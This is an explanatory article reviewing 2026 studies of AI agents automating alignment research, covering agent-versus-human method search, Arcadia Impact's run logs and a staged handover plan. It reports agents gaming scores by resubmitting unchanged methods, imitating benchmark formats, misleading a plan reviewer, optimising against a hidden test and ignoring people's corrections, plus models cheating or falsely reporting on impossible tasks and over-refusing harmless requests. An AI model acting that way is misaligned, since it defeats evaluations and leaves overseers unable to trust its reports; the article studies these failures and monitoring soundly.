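If a model resists pressure to lie in 40% of tests and training raises that to 70%, the method has closed half the gap to 100% (0.3 / 0.6).

The agents' goal was to raise the geometric mean of these gaps, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. It treats an unsolved benchmark much more harshly than an ordinary average does:

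| Gaps closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The geometric mean gives a score of zero to any method that makes no progress on one of the three benchmarks, whereas an ordinary average would let an agent do well on two and ignore the third. The geometric mean also makes the total depend largely on the hardest benchmark. The best sycophancy method, for example, closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another but scored only 26% overall.

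The best methods made progress on all ten failures:

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
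| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
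| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Thirty runs with a researcher's idea and thirty without

Twenty-eight human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each was a detailed plan that specified what to train the model towards and where the data would come from.

For each idea, a new team of agents received the plan and instructions to implement it faithfully, then improve it. The agents could add their own ideas, and could drop the plan if another approach clearly won after a fair trial. Their briefing called the plan "the starting point and the thing to beat, not a cage". For comparison, another team worked on the same failure and model without a plan.

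Teams with a researcher's plan scored about the same as teams without one. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers to find good methods.

The result is less precise than the group size of 30 would imply, because the runs were spread unevenly over seven failures, from seven runs of each kind for jailbreaks to one of each for power seeking. The pooled comparison would probably have detected a large benefit from human direction, but it could have missed a small benefit or one limited to one or two failures.

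The teams without a plan also had plenty of human ideas to draw on. Before every run, four other agents surveyed the published research and wrote instructions for reproducing each method they found. Chen and colleagues therefore say they tested whether agents that can already read the field's ideas gain anything when a person picks the starting idea, not whether human ideas help.

The best ideas for reducing deception show that the starting point may make little difference to the resulting method. A small model may give Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but give Sydney when a user offers a tip for a pleasing answer. The best human plan and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to the plain question. The human plan concentrated on prompts where pressure changed the model's answer. The agents' method added pairs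 of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods rather than simply contradict the user.

### Five different starting points

In these runs, all five agents on a team received the same human plan. Chen and colleagues also tested whether giving the agents different plans would help, as the April result suggested it might. They ran teams on jailbreaks with no human plan, with one shared plan, and with a different plan for each agent, seven times each.

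Neither kind of guidance helped. The teams without a plan had the highest average score, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The different plans made the search more varied at first. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety with the same entropy formula as in April. Teams with five plans started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared plan at 1.5. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits, which means they were working almost entirely within one family. The researchers calculated entropy over 11 methods at a time, and ten methods from one family plus one from another give 0.44 bits.

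The experiment shows that five different starting points don't help much if the agents can abandon them. None of the teams had to keep working in different directions, so the experiment didn't test what effect that would have.

### What people still chose

In both groups of 30 runs, people had already chosen the failure, the model, the benchmarks and the scoring formula. These were the same for both groups, so the comparison can't show whether agents would choose them well.

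To settle the fourth level, the researchers read about 25 questions and 25 answers for every benchmark, checking that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. They kept a benchmark only if the model's starting score was between 0.05 and 0.9, because a score near zero might mean the model lacked an ability, and a score near one would leave little to improve. They also told the agents which benchmarks counted and gave a one-line hint about how to improve on each. For a test of hallucination, the hint was to use only information in the passage.

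Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, similarly distinguishes experiments that pursue a given aim from research into what the aim should be and how to measure it. The agents' success is evidence about the first kind of work. An agent that is good at raising a deception score may have no special ability to decide whether deception is the right problem or whether the score measures it.

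### How the researchers' own ideas did

Chen and colleagues also tested the 30 human ideas as submitted. The 28 researchers had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and use AI to search for papers and write up the plan, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each submission. The team then implemented each idea and trained the model three times with different random seeds.

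The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On jailbreaks it closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and on sycophancy it closed 26%, compared with 12%. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. That average includes three failures where no human idea both improved every benchmark and preserved the model's general abilities. On the other four, the average was 8.6 hours.

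Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, because the agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again, while the researchers never saw a result. A researcher who had seen a first attempt damage the model's general abilities might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and motivation to develop strong ideas.

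The agents' advantage over human researchers looks especially large in one comparison from Anthropic's summary, where the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the humans closed 20%. The first number averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. The difference between the best methods is much smaller, since the same summary says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

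The agents have a clearer advantage on cost. Five agents running for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding the chips used to train the models. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

The agents' headline scores are also somewhat too high, because each is the best of roughly 150. As with April's random seeds, the highest of many scores tends to reflect luck as well as a good method.

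Suppose 150 methods all truly close 40% of the gap, and noise typically moves a score by four percentage points, which is plausible for a few benchmarks of about 200 questions each. The highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would appear to close about 50% of the gap although it was no better than the rest. The best of six equally good human ideas would be only about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and would appear to close about 45%. The winner would therefore still appear about five points better than the best human idea, which is half of its apparent advantage over the true 40%.

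This bias arises whenever someone reports the winner's score from the same test used to pick the winner, even if the agents don't cheat or make a mistake. It matters less when the methods truly differ a lot, and it could not explain a gap as large as 67% against 10% on jailbreaks. The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again on a test that was not used to choose it.

### Most agents used the field's favourite methods

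Chen and colleagues looked at all 1,601 methods the agents proposed and found that, for most failures, the agents settled on one way of training the model. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. In each case, the agents followed the dominant approach in the literature.

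The agents could change methods, so their choices were not just habit. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they began mostly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. They switched to preference optimization about halfway through, once it was getting better results.

The variety of directions did not track performance. It stayed roughly flat over a run, declining slightly, while scores kept rising. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But the easiest improvements usually come first in any search, so the timing alone is weak evidence that variety caused them.

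Two further runs suggest that the agents' habits may have hurt their results. In these runs, the agents could train with a method only after another AI model judged it surprising enough.

| Failure | Gap closed, ordinary run | Gap closed, surprising methods only | Result in a separate behavioural audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 23% | 34% | Worse than the ordinary run's method, and barely better than no training |
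| Power seeking | 41% | 41% | Much safer than the ordinary run's method |

Each failure had one run, so the results could be luck. Still, good methods evidently existed outside the families that the agents preferred. In the sycophancy run, the method that scored higher on the benchmarks did worse in the audit. Requiring novelty widened the search but did not make the score a better guide to real improvement.

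### Why distinct directions may have helped only in April

The two experiments seem to conflict on whether people should give agents different directions. No experiment has tested why, so the following explanations are speculative.

Chance is a serious possible explanation, because the April comparison had only one team of each kind. The August comparison on jailbreaks had seven, so it is more reliable, at least for jailbreaks.

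The directions also differed in detail, with April's agents receiving vague suggestions and August's receiving detailed plans. Vague suggestions had already worked better in April's development runs. If the level of detail explains the August result, that result is weak evidence on whether a person should point agents towards a broad area.

Agents may also benefit more from different directions when a problem has no established solution. The August agents could look up published remedies for sycophancy or jailbreaks, and a good one may be easy to find from any starting point. Weak-to-strong training had fewer proven methods to copy, so a team that settled on self-training early may have missed more by not trying other directions.

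April's agents remained spread out after receiving different directions, while August's converged within about 20 methods. The April teams may have done better because they stayed varied rather than because they started that way. Testing this would require some teams to keep their directions for a whole run.

### What held up outside the scored benchmarks

The study checked its methods in three ways that did not depend on the scores the agents were optimizing. The first used ten benchmarks that the agents never saw, one for each failure. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten.

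The second was Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The selected methods made the models safer on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This is the cleanest check on the best-of-150 bias, because the audits were not used to select the methods. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so any blind spots it has could have affected both roles.

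In the third check, the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had worked on, and the gains carried over. April's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 had not shown a clear gain, but it involved a much bigger jump in model size and used a production training system.

The audits also raise doubts about how much the top of a leaderboard means. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking:

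| Method audited | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower ratings mean safer behaviour. Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard, with little or none between the middle and the top. Higher benchmark scores may stop indicating safer behaviour beyond some point, or these small models may have reached the limit of what half an hour of training can do. Some methods near the top may also have got there by luck. Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell.

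### Damage that the capability check allowed

The study rejected methods that clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the study generally rejected a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points.

Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures, including deception and jailbreaks. The mathematics score fell by 10 points in the reward hacking run. Each drop by itself was small enough to be noise, so every method passed.

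All ten instruction-following scores fell. If training had no effect on following instructions, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). The best methods almost certainly made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, and checking each run separately could not detect it.

Anthropic's summary says that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than these results support. The revised paper by Chen and colleagues claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, and its title no longer includes the word "reliably". The researchers did not test some abilities, such as writing or programming, so damage to those could have gone unnoticed.

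### One benchmark was not enough

To find out whether using several benchmarks mattered, the researchers had one team optimize for a single prompt injection benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% and −12%, where the negative figure means the model did worse than before.

Yet the same method closed 69% of the gap on the held-out benchmark. If that had been the only check, the method would have looked like a general fix. Passing one unseen test is therefore weak evidence that a method works broadly, because the unseen test may resemble the one the agents optimized for.

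On jailbreaks, three larger teams each raised their score on a different benchmark, but almost none of the gain carried over to the other two benchmarks. Models could also raise their score on a single benchmark by refusing more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for this reason closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for methods they accepted. In the most extreme case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

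The same problem appeared when 12 agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The researchers had foreseen this, and their rules excluded the method. A safety score that ignores usefulness is a misspecified objective, and an agent that also wrote its own rules would have had to foresee the problem while searching for the highest score.

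### The methods flagged for cheating

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the best-of-many bias. In the other 13, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, misled the program that reviewed their plans, or did both.

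Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a resubmission of a method that already worked. None of the 39 became a reported result, so cheating does not explain the main findings.

The 2.4% figure counts only the cheating that the monitor caught, so the true rate may be higher. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that optimized harder for its score might hide its reasoning, tamper with the evaluation or select its results more subtly.

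### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

The study's last experiment was closer to how an AI company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some training relevant to alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. To keep the experiment fast, the agent could choose the training data but not the training method, so it had less freedom than the agents in the main study.

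It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this solution is roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production alignment procedure.

That comparison favors the agent, because its 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts and was scored on the same audit that guided its search. The production procedure also has to cover many problems outside the ten that the study did not measure, such as political bias. The result suggests that agents can quickly fix known failures in a large model, but not that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of its alignment training. Nobody tested whether extensive further training on other tasks would undo the improvement.

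### Failures without a benchmark

Every success in the study depended on somebody having noticed a failure and built a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues mention failures that have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare, and others that seemed too minor in weaker models to justify one but could become dangerous in more capable models. Without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimize, so the freedom to choose a direction is of little use.

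Failures that take a long time to appear are also difficult. An agent can test hundreds of methods if each test takes half an hour, but some failures may emerge only after a model has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run fewer long ones.

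They also propose using AI to make more kinds of failure measurable. One system would predict how the next generation of models will fail, based on its training and on how earlier generations failed. Another would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that the model could not easily recognize as a test. Someone would still need to find those first examples and decide that the behaviour was a failure.

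## Arcadia Impact's logs of automated alignment runs

Chen and colleagues' agents occasionally resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The problem was far worse in one of Arcadia Impact's runs, where such resubmissions replaced most of the research. Arcadia Impact described that run and two others in an August 2026 forum post, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study!* According to Arcadia Impact's *learnings from starting an ai safety research team*, the team has eight people, is based in London and works closely with the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

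The post is valuable because the team examined what agents did between submissions, which scores alone don't reveal. But the team aims to study how such runs fail, and it chose the three runs in the post as illustrations. They are evidence of what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### The set-up and the check-ins

In each run, four to six agents running on Claude models received a task and a description of how the team would score their work. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each containing a hypothesis and a result. An automatic evaluation that the agents could not see scored every submission and posted the score to a shared leaderboard. The agents could also read each other's submissions and comments. The agents worked at the third level of choice because they chose what to try after people had set the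 problem and the scoring method.

The team's main tool for analysing a run is the *check-in*. Partway through, the team copies an agent's conversation and asks the copy what its current goal is and whether it would behave differently if there were no other agents, no leaderboard and no single winner. Questioning a copy leaves the original agent undisturbed. A judge model then compares the agent's stated goal and its behaviour with what the researchers wanted, and gives a score from 0, for an agent that tries only to improve the measurement, to 100, for one that pursues the intended outcome.

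Check-ins rely largely on self-report. Arcadia Impact acknowledges that an agent could lie, and even an honest agent may be wrong about why it acts as it does. The question about competition is also leading, since it implies that the leaderboard may have distorted the agent's behaviour. A low score is therefore most useful for identifying a part of the log that somebody should read, while a high score is weak reassurance because an agent that hid its gaming well would also get one.

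### Teaching synthetic concepts

In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up associations. A bundle might link the colour red, dogs and triangles, and a model that had learned the bundle could fill in a missing item from the others. The score was accuracy on unseen examples, provided the model stayed coherent.

The score climbed steadily. The researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and submitted valuable work. The check-ins gave a less flattering picture:

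- One agent abandoned its own experiment to copy a rival's.
- Another dismissed the practice score as "uninformative" and optimised directly for the hidden one.
- A third decided that differences between its best methods were mostly noise, then made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row.

When asked, the third agent correctly explained that the leaderboard counted each agent's best result, so every near-duplicate gave it another chance at a high score. It said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) helps to explain when this becomes tempting. Once a method is strong, the differences between candidates are often smaller than the noise in the evaluation, so testing another near-duplicate can raise the best score as much as trying a new idea.

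Optimising for the hidden score is more serious than copying, because it turns a held-out test into a practice test, as happened in Anthropic's April experiment. Researchers copy each other all the time, and the set-up allowed it, although it reduces variety. Arcadia Impact judged that none of this spoiled the run, but the researcher had missed it, and the rising score gave no reason to look again.

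### Agents that built harder tests for themselves

In another run, the agents had to train a model to change its behaviour. The change had to survive further training and not reduce the model's general abilities. To evaluate the submitted models, the team put each one through the same round of further training and then checked whether the change remained.

The score reached its ceiling almost immediately, so it could no longer separate good methods from better ones. The agents independently began building harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and eventually found one that worked. The team considers the result correct and useful, and the run by far the most successful of the three. The team then repeated the run with one agent fewer. The new agents also concluded that the score was useless, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

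Arcadia Impact thinks the run went well because the agents could not raise the score, which left them free to pursue the purpose of the task. That may be right, but the three runs also had different tasks, and this one had a clear technical goal. A fair test would give two groups of agents the same task, with a score that only one group could still raise.

Of the alignment cases, this one comes closest to agents setting their own objective. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sibyl-AutoResearch* that a broken metric should prompt researchers to criticise the measurement instead of optimising it again. The Arcadia agents did this without being told to.

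However, the agents did not choose the problem. People had already said what the method should achieve, and making an existing test harder is a much smaller step than deciding what to test. A score stuck at its ceiling is also easier to notice than a score that keeps rising for the wrong reasons, which looks like progress. The leaderboard ignored the agents' own tests, so the agents had nothing to gain from making them easy.

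Agents in a larger study usually did the opposite. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 800 logs from eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks. In 68% of the logs, the agent replaced the required measure with one it could do well on. For most tasks, nothing outside the agent checked whether its approach was sound.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, directly tested whether agents can choose what to measure. The researchers asked an AI agent to build benchmarks for other research agents and revise them over ten rounds, and varied how much direction people gave. With no direction, the agent chose the subject itself. In the other two rows below, people asked for a test of whether AI can tell if a scientist's reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism.

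| Direction from people | Score of the model that built the benchmark | Score of a model kept out of the process | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 98 |
| One sentence | 84 | 81 | 83 |
| A detailed brief and selected sources | 44 | 39 | 66 |

Models that already score 98 on a benchmark have almost no room to improve. One sentence of direction helped little, while the detailed brief roughly halved two of the three scores. The unaided result comes from a single run on a different subject, so the subject may explain some of the gap. Low scores alone are also a poor goal, because an impossible test would produce the lowest scores. Li and colleagues therefore had AI judges reject benchmarks that were incorrect, infeasible or pointless. In one rejected version, the answers had leaked into files that the models being tested could read.

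Arcadia's agents had a working test and a definite goal, and only had to make the test tougher. Meta's agent had to decide what a good test would be. Agents may be considerably better at making an existing test tougher, which is a small part of what a person does when choosing an objective.

### A blog post that barely changed

The most open-ended task was to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers have been absorbing their opinions from Claude. The task had no clear measure of success, so language models judged the post. The team had expected little from this run.

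The agents quickly studied the judges and found that the same text could score 5.75 on one attempt and 3.0 on another. All of them settled on resubmitting the same post until it happened to score well. After about 150 submissions, they had changed little except wording and sentence order.

The team noticed and stepped in three times:

| What the team did | How the agents responded |
|---|---|
| Left comments asking them to try new things | Made slightly larger changes to the wording, which did not raise the score |
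| Changed how the score weighted its parts | Worked out that half of it now came from a model debating the post, ran practice debates and concluded that this was noisy too |
| Supplied a draft that the researcher had been writing | Submitted the draft and saw that it scored poorly |

After each request from Arcadia Impact, the agents went back to resubmitting. Arcadia Impact points out that its requests conflicted with the original instruction to maximise the score, which the agents kept following. The agents were therefore not ignoring people altogether, but this still leaves a practical problem for anyone supervising such a run, because people had seen what was wrong and could not fix it by telling the agents.

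Clearer instructions at the start might work better than corrections later. In preliminary experiments with other companies' models, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated when the task instructions explicitly prohibited it.

The brief may have made matters worse by requiring the agents to argue for a predetermined conclusion. Arcadia Impact says the agents may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable. The team repeated the run with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions, and the agents again resubmitted in the hope of a luckier result. The repeat does not show whether the brief contributed, because the agents still had to argue for the same conclusion.

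A better scoring rule can remove much of the incentive. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) had agents invent watermarks, hidden signals that identify text as AI-generated. They scored each method by its worst result across five secret keys, so one lucky draw could not help. They also told the first agent in each run that it had four submissions and every later agent that it had only one left. With this setup, agents produced more creative methods and spent less effort adjusting settings, which fits the finding from Anthropic's April experiment that only very tight limits helped. However, the cheapest model they tried still only adjusted an existing method.

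Averaging many judgements would have made resubmission pointless, but it would not have fully fixed Arcadia's blog-post run, because the agents would still have been writing for a judge that may have rewarded the wrong things.

### Do other groups' logs look similar?

Arcadia Impact says it is hard to predict when agents will cheat, but it also found that reruns fail in much the same way. So even if nobody can predict how a new task will go, a short trial run could show what a longer one would do.

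The similarity was striking in places. In both blog-post runs, agents calculated Claude's share of the code in Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, and made that figure their main evidence, although nobody had suggested it.

All of Arcadia's agents were Claude models, however, so the reruns may reflect the habits of one model family. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared agents working unsupervised, with the same instructions, on a task involving recordings of Quran recitation. One agent kept its methods general even when this lowered its score. Another reduced its error by any available means, including memorising the data the researchers scored it on. Each behaved consistently across its runs. Other models might therefore have treated Arcadia's leaderboard differently.

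*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports that researchers read the agents' logs and found no significant reward hacking. The agents spent six days on each of two questions taken from unpublished papers, one of them about the personas that language models adopt. They could repeatedly send drafts to AI reviewers, and one agent went through ten rounds of rejection. The agents even dropped attractive claims when their experiments failed to support them.

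One of those agents planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents exceeded the length limits, and an author of one of the original papers described the agent's prose as "dense and heavily hedged". The original authors rejected both submissions.

The agents in that study had no rivals and no leaderboard, which may be why they did not resubmit in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Fei and colleagues also found almost no gaming of review scores in their 800 logs, where agents reviewed their own reports. But in 82.5% of those logs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its work and then reported the conclusion anyway. An AI judge labelled the logs, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 50. Removing the leaderboard might therefore stop one kind of misconduct without making unsupported conclusions less common.

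### More output than people can read

Two hundred submissions would take about 17 hours to review at five minutes each, which is longer than the run that produced them. Five minutes may also be too short, because the agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as a run went on. Even in the successful training run, one late submission had the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2" in its title. The team had to work out what such submissions meant before it could trust the result.

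Researchers' overall impressions of the runs were sometimes too favorable and sometimes too harsh. The researcher on the synthetic-concepts run missed the gaming. The researcher on the blog-post task dismissed the entire repeat run, but check-ins showed periods of real work. One agent had restarted with a fresh context, stopped resubmitting and begun collecting data from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. It went back to chasing the score after it lost first place.

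Arcadia Impact suspects that researchers form a view of a run and then ask an AI model to search the logs for what they already expect to find. Two misjudged runs are weak evidence of a general tendency, but Leeman and colleagues criticised the A-Lab for much the same habit of looking only for confirmation.

The restarted agent's behaviour also suggests that a long history of score-chasing helps keep an agent chasing scores. Resubmission was rarer for Chen and colleagues, who began every attempt in a fresh session, but their set-up differed in too many other ways to show whether this was the reason. Arcadia plans to test restarting agents when their goals drift.

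Having an AI monitor read the logs helps only partly. Li and colleagues assembled 169 logs that contained cheating, most of it planted in honest logs, and asked models to identify the exact commands responsible. The typical log had over a million characters, about as much as two novels, and 264 commands, only one of which was cheating. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed commands and false accusations. Noticing that a log contains cheating should be easier than finding the exact command. But every log in the test contained cheating, so the scores don't show how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

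Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, because agents may learn to produce work that gets past reviewers.

People can still keep up when there is less to read and it is in a standard form. Gloaguen and colleagues manually reviewed 52 watermarking methods, all built from the same four basic parts. They identified 39 new components and tested what each contributed. This took considerable effort, but it showed which ideas were new and which were adjustments to old ones.

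## Handing over alignment research in stages

Arcadia Impact's researchers struggled to keep up with a handful of agents that ran for 16 hours. Automating alignment research would mean running far more agents for far longer. A leading proposal is to do it in stages, with agents starting on work that people can measure and later proposing research directions and the measures themselves. Bowkis and colleagues set out a version of this plan in May 2026 and argued that it could fail without anybody noticing.

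### The plan

In their sketch, an AI company builds a series of models, each more capable than the last. Many copies of the current model work with human researchers to align its successor. Together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which helps assess the model after it.

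| | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Raise alignment scores, build tests, monitor other models | Invent measures and whole approaches, propose directions within them, write more and more of the safety assessment |
| People | Set targets and broad directions, interpret the results, write the safety assessment | Evaluate what the agents produce, steer at a high level, allocate resources |

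In the early stage, people hand over the lower levels of choice and some of the third. In the later stage, they hand over much of the fourth, because agents then help decide what counts as success. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people in the later stage to a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant. But funding bodies usually rely on reviewers who do similar research, and few such people may be left once agents have done the research for years.

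The plan works only if the first model in the series is not scheming and the steps between models are small enough for each model to align the next. A mistake at any step carries forward, because a scheming model would be helping to assess its successor.

### How far the handover had gone by late 2026

OpenAI has set dates for its own handover. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which it says could also work on alignment.

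That goal has become less ambitious, at least in its wording. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, OpenAI spoke in autumn 2025 of a fully autonomous research system. By June 2026, its chief executive and chief scientist expected only that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the research alongside people (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They added that deciding what is worth doing would be a key long-term role for people.

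A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may reflect researchers learning what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

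People still made most of the agenda choices. OpenAI's September report states that people set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That share is a poor measure of influence, though, because a plan that redirects a year of work may take only a paragraph. In interviews for the November report, staff criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from people, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

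At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude itself. Both companies therefore seem to be in the early stage, although their figures cover AI research in general, and the pattern in alignment research could be different.

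### Why the remaining errors may be the hardest to see

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that agents deliberately sabotage the research. Their argument is about honest mistakes:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced model is aligned, so researchers measure proxies and judge what the results imply.
2. That judgement is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. So is steering a body of research, which requires deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the directions together cover enough ground.
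3. Agents trained on people's approval learn to satisfy a judgement that is itself flawed.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.
5. Agents therefore have to get these tasks right the first time, and nobody has a reliable way to train them to do so.

To support the second step, Bowkis and colleagues point to nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistaken judgement, but also that experiments can correct it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth step, that alignment researchers can't safely wait for such a correction.

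Invented numbers make the third step easier to see. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the 80 obvious ones and 10% of the 20 subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training then removes exactly the errors they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. The work is much better, but the same reviewers would catch only about 9 of the remaining 26 errors, or 35%, so a clean review is now weaker evidence that the work is free of errors.

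Current models sometimes cut corners when they can't succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These results are evidence that agents will produce work that only looks successful. Because people caught these errors, they aren't evidence that reviewers are missing many subtler ones.

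Measurable work also involves judgements, so keeping agents on it would not avoid the problem entirely. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous reply. A comment on *Scalable oversight at Resolution* makes the same point about the whole research process, and adds that closely related models lack the independent error correction that different human research groups provide. One answer is that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can instruct the agents to avoid any shared error they notice, though this depends on people being able to recognise the error.

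### Ten tests that share one flaw

Even if every individual result is sound, people may combine the results badly. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model has a dangerous flaw and that each test for it misses 20% of the time. If ten tests are independent, the chance that all of them miss is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that one shared mistake defeats every test. The chance that all ten miss becomes

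0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 5%

The shared mistake soon makes further tests of the same kind almost worthless:

| Number of tests | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a 5% chance of a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 5.0% |

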